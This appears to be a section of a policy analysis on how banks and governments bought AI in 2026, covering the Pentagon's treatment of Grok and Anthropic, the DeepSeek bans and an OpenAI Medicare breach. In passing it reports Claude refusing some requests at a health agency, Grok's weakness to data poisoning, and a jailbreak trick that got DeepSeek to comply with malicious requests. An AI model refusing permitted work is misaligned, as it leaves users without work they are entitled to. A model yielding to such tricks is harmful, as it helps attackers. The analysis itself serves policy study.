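In the week before Reuters published its report, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages. People disagree about AI's role. On 17 November, Fortune ran a headline saying that the Trump administration was starting to admit that rogue AI was attacking bank accounts. But a day later, Forlini (2026) reported in *A failure of implementation* that officials had ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner blamed the bank and NSA outages on badly implemented software patches.

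On that account, AI was an indirect cause. Models were finding security flaws faster than engineers could safely fix them, and banks were rushing the fixes because attackers could find the same flaws. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 employees and hired 1,000 contractors to patch weaknesses that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. The explanation is plausible and comes from several people, but Warner's office was relaying a conclusion rather than publishing an investigation.

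If the patches caused the outages, the outages are an example of harm from powerful AI that a bank can't avoid by refusing to buy it, not evidence that the banks' own agents had run out of control. A bank with no AI would still have to fix its software before someone else used a model to find the holes. It could take more time only if attackers were slow to get such models.

### Why rising sales don't settle the question

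The total use of AI kept growing in 2026, though this may not mean that buyers ignored the danger. In August, Reuters cited a source who said that Anthropic's run rate, which usually means recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). The Business Times reported on 13 August that OpenAI's run rate was over $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). If both figures measure the same thing, OpenAI's revenue grew by about 75 percent in less than seven weeks. More likely, they measure different things or one of them is wrong.

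Surveys of buyers also show growth. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 percent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents beyond trials, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's series rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. OpenAI said in June that more than 5 million people used Codex every week.

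Most of these figures are too early to show a reaction to the events of July. The Codex figure predates the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's revenue figure covers only about two weeks after the break-in became public. The McKinsey and Census figures appeared in August, so they mostly describe earlier decisions. Large companies also take months to change a contract.

A more basic problem with later totals is that they could rise even if distrust led some firms to buy less. Suppose 100 banks each spend $1 million a year on agents. After an incident, the 20 most worried banks cut their spending by half, and the other 80 raise theirs by half. Total spending still rises from $100 million to $130 million (20 × 0.5 + 80 × 1.5). Without the incident, all 100 banks might have raised their spending by half, for a total of $150 million. In that case, the incident would have cost developers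 $20 million in sales, even though total spending grew by 30 percent.

The totals also don't show how firms restrict the AI they buy. A bank that becomes more careful may even spend more, for instance by paying for a second agent to check the first. And a large part of OpenAI's revenue comes from individuals, and their choices are weak evidence of how banks behave.

To find out what worried buyers did, a researcher would need records of which models individual firms used, and what they allowed those models to do, before and after July 2026. The researcher could compare firms that were worried beforehand with similar firms that were not. If the worried firms slowed adoption more, that would be good evidence of caution. If they slowed only where their competitors did too, that would suggest competition limited how far they could act on their worries.

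### What firms will pay for safety

There seem to be few public cases of a company leaving a frontier AI supplier, or refusing to buy from one, because it thought the system was dangerous. This is limited evidence that companies are indifferent to the danger, because they rarely announce what they decided not to buy, and doing so might annoy a supplier they will need later. After July 2026, a worried buyer also had no obviously safer supplier to switch to.

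Opinion surveys can't fill this gap. The 65 percent of respondents at Samsung who saw security dangers in AI tools didn't have to give anything up to say so. A better survey would show managers pairs of agents that differ in price, capability and accident rate, and ask which they would buy. Suppose one agent has a 10 percent yearly chance of a $60 million accident and another has a 1 percent chance, and most managers choose the safer agent when it costs $3 million more but not when it costs $4 million more. The safer agent prevents an average of $5.4 million in accident losses a year, so these managers value it at less than the losses it prevents. They may expect someone else to pay for part of the damage, or they may not believe the accident rates.

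Hypothetical choices are still easier than real ones because they don't affect anyone's pay. A developer could run a more convincing test by offering its customers two real versions of an agent, one of which stops more often to ask for approval, and varying the difference in price. The developer would learn how much work its customers will give up for a more cautious agent, but it might not want to publish the results.

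According to Reuters' sources, banks have accepted agents that work for shorter periods, reach fewer systems and do less, and have prepared other ways to do the work. These measures cost money or reduce what banks earn from an agent, so banks seem willing to pay for safety when they can provide it themselves and see that it works. It is less clear whether they would pay a developer the same amount for a model that needs fewer restrictions, because they would have to take the developer's word that it needs fewer.

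## How governments buy AI they have been warned about

A bank's directors can decide for themselves how to respond to a warning about an AI agent. In a government, the experts who test a system often work in a different office from the officials who buy it, and both may answer to a politician who wants it quickly. Whether an expert's warning can stop a purchase depends on procurement rules, which are the laws, orders and contract terms that govern what a public body may buy.

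### Who can object

The US president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets most of the rules for how federal agencies use and buy AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, is strictest about "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Someone outside the project must review the assessment, and an official must accept the remaining risk. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system.

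An expert's objection therefore goes on record but isn't a veto. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safety requirement in writing, for example if following it would seriously obstruct important work. The same memorandum makes that officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which gives the officer a reason to grant waivers.

A companion memorandum on contracts, M-25-22, says agencies should forbid suppliers to train public models on government data without permission, and should make it easy to change supplier. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which is mainly about political neutrality but also tells agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as system cards. None of the three memoranda limits how often an agent may exceed its permissions.

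The two memoranda from April don't cover AI in national security systems, which include those used for intelligence work, commanding troops and controlling weapons. The military has its own rules, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This clause limits which uses a developer can forbid but doesn't make the product safer.

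A system also needs security accreditation before it can handle government data. Civilian agencies use a scheme called FedRAMP, and the Pentagon rates cloud services by Impact Level. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and Levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks. These ratings mainly reflect whether a service protects the data it stores, so a model can have a high rating and still give bad advice. In NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, reporters asked whether staff could use ChatGPT for intelligence analysis, targeting or work on weapons. An official did not answer the question, saying instead that the tools had Level 5 certification.

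Britain gives suppliers more chance to defend themselves. Under the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, a minister can bar a company from public contracts as a threat to national security. The minister must first investigate and let the company respond, and the company can appeal to a court. But Britain can also exempt contracts from the act on national security grounds, so a company in a dispute with the army might not get this protection. The UK AI Security Institute can't stop a ministry from buying a model that did badly in its tests.

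A contract can also require evidence about the product. A city or ministry can use the European Union's voluntary model clauses for buying AI to make the supplier of a high-risk system explain how it works, keep records of its operation and submit to an audit.

### The warnings about Grok

Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that a classified National Security Agency (NSA) review of language models in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok, the model built by Elon Musk's company xAI, that it did not find with Anthropic's Claude (*Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot*, 2026). They said the finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

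Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok. Officials thought its guardrails were weak, its training data was hard to trace, and xAI had not done enough to find the model's flaws by attacking it. In July 2025, under President Trump, the same office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic got similar contracts.

Officials continued to warn about Grok. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that sent memos about its safety up the chain of command. At the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, another team reported that Grok failed in ordinary cases as well as unusual ones. Testers also found it more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated data corrupts what a model learns. Johnson left in February 2026, partly because he felt safety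 had become an afterthought, according to the newspaper's sources. When the newspaper asked him about this, he referred it to a post praising his team.

That same month the Pentagon and xAI agreed on the use of Grok in classified systems, according to a 23 February Axios report cited in Senator Elizabeth Warren's (2026) letter to Hegseth. Her case against Grok is based mostly on press reports, including one that hundreds of thousands of private conversations with it had turned up on Google. She also asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its normal testing and evaluation for purchases, and if so, how.

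Musk and xAI did not respond to The Wall Street Journal. Musk had said he was committed to preventing child exploitation, and in January he announced that only paying customers could use Grok's image tools, but this did not address the security concerns. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said the department was excited to have xAI on board. Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, said his agency had followed its established procedures.

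There were some reasonable arguments for buying Grok. The version the NSA had reviewed was more than a year old by then, though the later tests suggest that some of the problems remained. A second supplier for classified work would also make the Pentagon less dependent on the first. And officials found Grok good at playing the enemy in war games, where weak guardrails may be an advantage. But these arguments support using Grok only for some tasks, and the public record doesn't show what limits, if any, the Pentagon imposed.

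### The uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects, and in June 2025 Claude received accreditation for sensitive unclassified work. The Pentagon's contracts already prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and nobody at the Pentagon had called these limits a security risk.

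In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake might do. He also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

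The Pentagon's main reason was that the government, not a company, should decide how to use its weapons and intelligence within the law. Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's terms would seem to have ruled out little that the department wanted to do, but people can disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" or a weapon "autonomous", and an army has good reason not to want a supplier deciding this during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call for permission to make an exception.

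The department also wanted to move quickly because of its rivals. The White House's AI Action Plan requires the armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI" to keep their global superiority (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for those that needed it, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company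 a supply chain risk.

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. They were obeying the president, so their actions don't show what they thought of Claude, but they could presumably do without it. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to stop using it, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify possible targets. Removing a system during a war could be more dangerous than keeping it for a while, even if its user distrusts the supplier.

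Other evidence is harder to reconcile with real fear of Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, and OMB was preparing rules to let other agencies use it.

### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had used two laws. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment. She added that the Pentagon was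 free to choose another supplier, but not to ban every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic.

In Washington on 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority therefore decided that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges didn't dispute that Anthropic had acted without a bad motive. They thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result.

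The evidence for that fear was fairly weak. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. The appeals court also cited a report that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. But the district court in California had found that an unnamed executive raised a question with another supplier about the operation, that Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection.

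The government had also given up its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivering it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it. But every developer trains its own model. Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a good reason to be careful with any model, including Grok, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon should exclude only Claude, unless it had some other reason to distrust Anthropic.

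After the ruling, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products." Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when Michael was asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for war or supply chain activities, or for the things Anthropic refused to do. His answer does not rule out other uses.

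On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier because its model might refuse an order. Developers that want military contracts would then have a reason to train their models to refuse less, though some may not want the contracts enough to do so. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

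### Safe models and permitted uses

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic mixed the question of whether the model is safe, meaning it does what its users intend and resists attack, with the separate question of what people may use it for. A government could use a perfectly reliable model to spy on its citizens, and a model's failures might do no harm if it only fills in travel forms.

| | Grok | Claude |
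|---|---|---|
| Reported problems with the model | Security concerns in the NSA's review, weak guardrails, vulnerability to data poisoning | Refused some requests at a health agency |
| Limits on use that the developer demanded | None that go beyond the law | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare |
| Pentagon's decision in 2026 | Allowed on classified systems and GenAI.mil | Excluded |

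The decisions tracked suppliers' limits on use rather than the reported problems with the models. Other officials could have had good, undisclosed reasons to prefer Grok, such as later classified tests. But when Hegseth met Amodei in February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call it unsafe. He objected to any supplier having a veto.

Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic had built its policy preferences into Claude, which could leave troops with ineffective equipment, according to Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon's supply chain, a top official says* (2026). To an army, a model that may refuse a lawful order is unreliable, even if the same tendency makes it safer for everyone else. But the two limits in Anthropic's contract were only promises by the buyer. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked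 Claude to do.

Anthropic's position on weapons was also partly a warning about its own product. Anthropic said Claude wasn't reliable enough for a particular job, and the buyer insisted on the right to decide that for itself. This is a strange case for either view of cautious buyers, because the seller urged restraint.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon makes it harder to say that Anthropic's limits alone caused its break with the department. NOTUS reports that the agreement allows lawful uses but limits domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some other high-stakes decisions. OpenAI says it enforces these limits partly by controlling its own safety systems and supplying its models through the cloud. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If he was right, the Pentagon gave up very little to OpenAI. Otherwise, it accepted from OpenAI much of what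 it had refused from Anthropic, which would support Judge Lin's view that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

On 31 August, four days after Lin's ruling, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil. Google's Gemini had been there since December 2025, and 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff had used the platform. Both new systems had Level 5 accreditation, and Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing. So the Pentagon did wait for one kind of check, on security. It also restricted both systems to unclassified work on this platform.

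### The bans on DeepSeek

Governments acted much faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free chatbot became popular in January 2025. Within a few weeks, Australia, Taiwan, several South Korean ministries and some American agencies and states had banned the chatbot from official devices. They did so without waiting for a leak, mainly because they worried that it sent users' data to China, where the law can require companies to help the security services.

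The bans cost these governments very little, because DeepSeek was new and their staff could use an American chatbot instead. Suppose a ministry would save $1 million a year with DeepSeek and $900,000 with its best substitute. A ban would then cost it $100,000 a year. If a serious leak would cost $50 million, the ban is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by more than 0.2 percentage points ($100,000 ÷ $50 million). Without a substitute, the ban would cost $1 million a year and would have to lower the chance by more than 2 percentage points.

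The bans were also easy for officials to defend. An official who allows DeepSeek may be blamed for a leak, but nobody is likely to complain that a ministry used ChatGPT instead. The Indian official who turned down RotaShield faced similar incentives, but his decision deprived children of a vaccine that had no substitute.

Most of the bans were about the service and who could read its data, not about how the model behaved. DeepSeek's model is open-weight, so an agency could have run it without sending anything to China, but any faults in the model would have remained. In September 2025, too late to explain the bans, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The center may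 be biased, since it belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, but the difference is very large.

A pause can bring improvements, as it did in South Korea. The country's privacy regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended in February 2025 and allowed them again about ten weeks later, in April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data. As with Samsung and ChatGPT, the developer could address much of the objection without changing the model.

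### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia had banned DeepSeek without any known breach, but it took no comparable step against OpenAI when it learned of the Medicare breach in September 2026. The prime minister expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, and the government began an urgent review of its AI laws (The News International, *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

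By December the government also had a taskforce, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the breach had strengthened the case for an AI safety law in 2027. There is no public sign that Australia cancelled, suspended or rewrote a contract or purchase because of the breach. Agencies may have made quiet changes, since they don't announce every decision not to renew a subscription.

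A boycott would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Australia was also already in dispute with Washington over its rules for American technology companies, Cyprus Mail reported, and may have been reluctant to start another.

Australia could still use its contracts to get earlier warnings, though only from developers that want its business. Information Age reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, about four weeks before it told the government. Its email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. If a contract had required OpenAI to notify a named official within 72 hours of finding any breach of a government system, Australia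 would have known by 15 August.

### Substitutes, rivals and the final say

Governments could more easily refuse a product when they had another supplier, but they did not always refuse the more dangerous one. Those that refused DeepSeek could use similar chatbots from rivals that kept the data out of China. The Pentagon's choice was less obvious. On 24 February Claude was still the only major chatbot approved for classified work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Even as Anthropic moves deeper into enterprise, it hits a wall* (2026). The deal with xAI had become public only the day before. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. His own department's experts had warned about the model from one of them.

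Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought Anthropic's bargaining power was limited because its competitors were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, Fortune (2026) reported. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected minimal effects from losing Claude because the company did not depend on any one supplier, according to another Fortune article (2026). Competition can therefore weaken a developer that insists on safeguards if the buyer considers them a nuisance. The view that buyers will reward safety assumes that they want the kind a developer is offering.

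Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, doubted that Grok was as good as Claude at everything the military needed. If he was right, the Pentagon gave up some capability to avoid Anthropic's conditions. So even a buyer in a hurry will accept a worse product to get something it values, and different officials might have accepted one for the sake of security.

Military rivalry with China encouraged the United States to quickly adopt American AI and quickly reject Chinese AI. Refusing a Chinese chatbot did not weaken its position against China, but the Pentagon believed that refusing an American one could leave it behind. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), an official said the department was "moving at wartime speed" to stay ahead of its adversaries. The need to stay ahead is a strong argument for quickly adopting systems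 that find targets or detect missiles. It is a much weaker argument for GenAI.mil, where people mostly use AI for documents about personnel, logistics and contracts, because a few months' delay in that work would hardly let another country overtake the United States.

The Pentagon changed its mind about Grok for reasons other than rivalry with China, which was already a rival in 2024. Grok had improved by 2026, and the Pentagon wanted an alternative to Claude. The people in charge had also changed. In 2024 individual offices could act on the NSA's warning, and some did. Later, political appointees who wanted AI everywhere made the decision, and the experts could only send them memos. At the GSA, officials were told to put xAI's logo on a website where federal staff try out AI models, but in late February Grok was still missing from the site, largely because of safety concerns.

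The designation of Anthropic shows the same concentration of power. The law that Judge Lin applied required Hegseth to consult other officials, find that no milder measure would work, and inform Congress. The only detailed case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who had been negotiating the contract and was angry about how the talks had gone. He wrote the memo three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Lin found that the department's procedural errors mattered, while the appeals court, applying the other law, excused them as harmless.

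Congress could require someone outside the negotiations to write such an assessment before the announcement. It could also extend OMB's requirement for high-impact AI to the military, so that an official who overrules a warning has to accept the risk in a signed statement. A secretary could still buy Grok or exclude Claude, but would first have to put the reasons on record.
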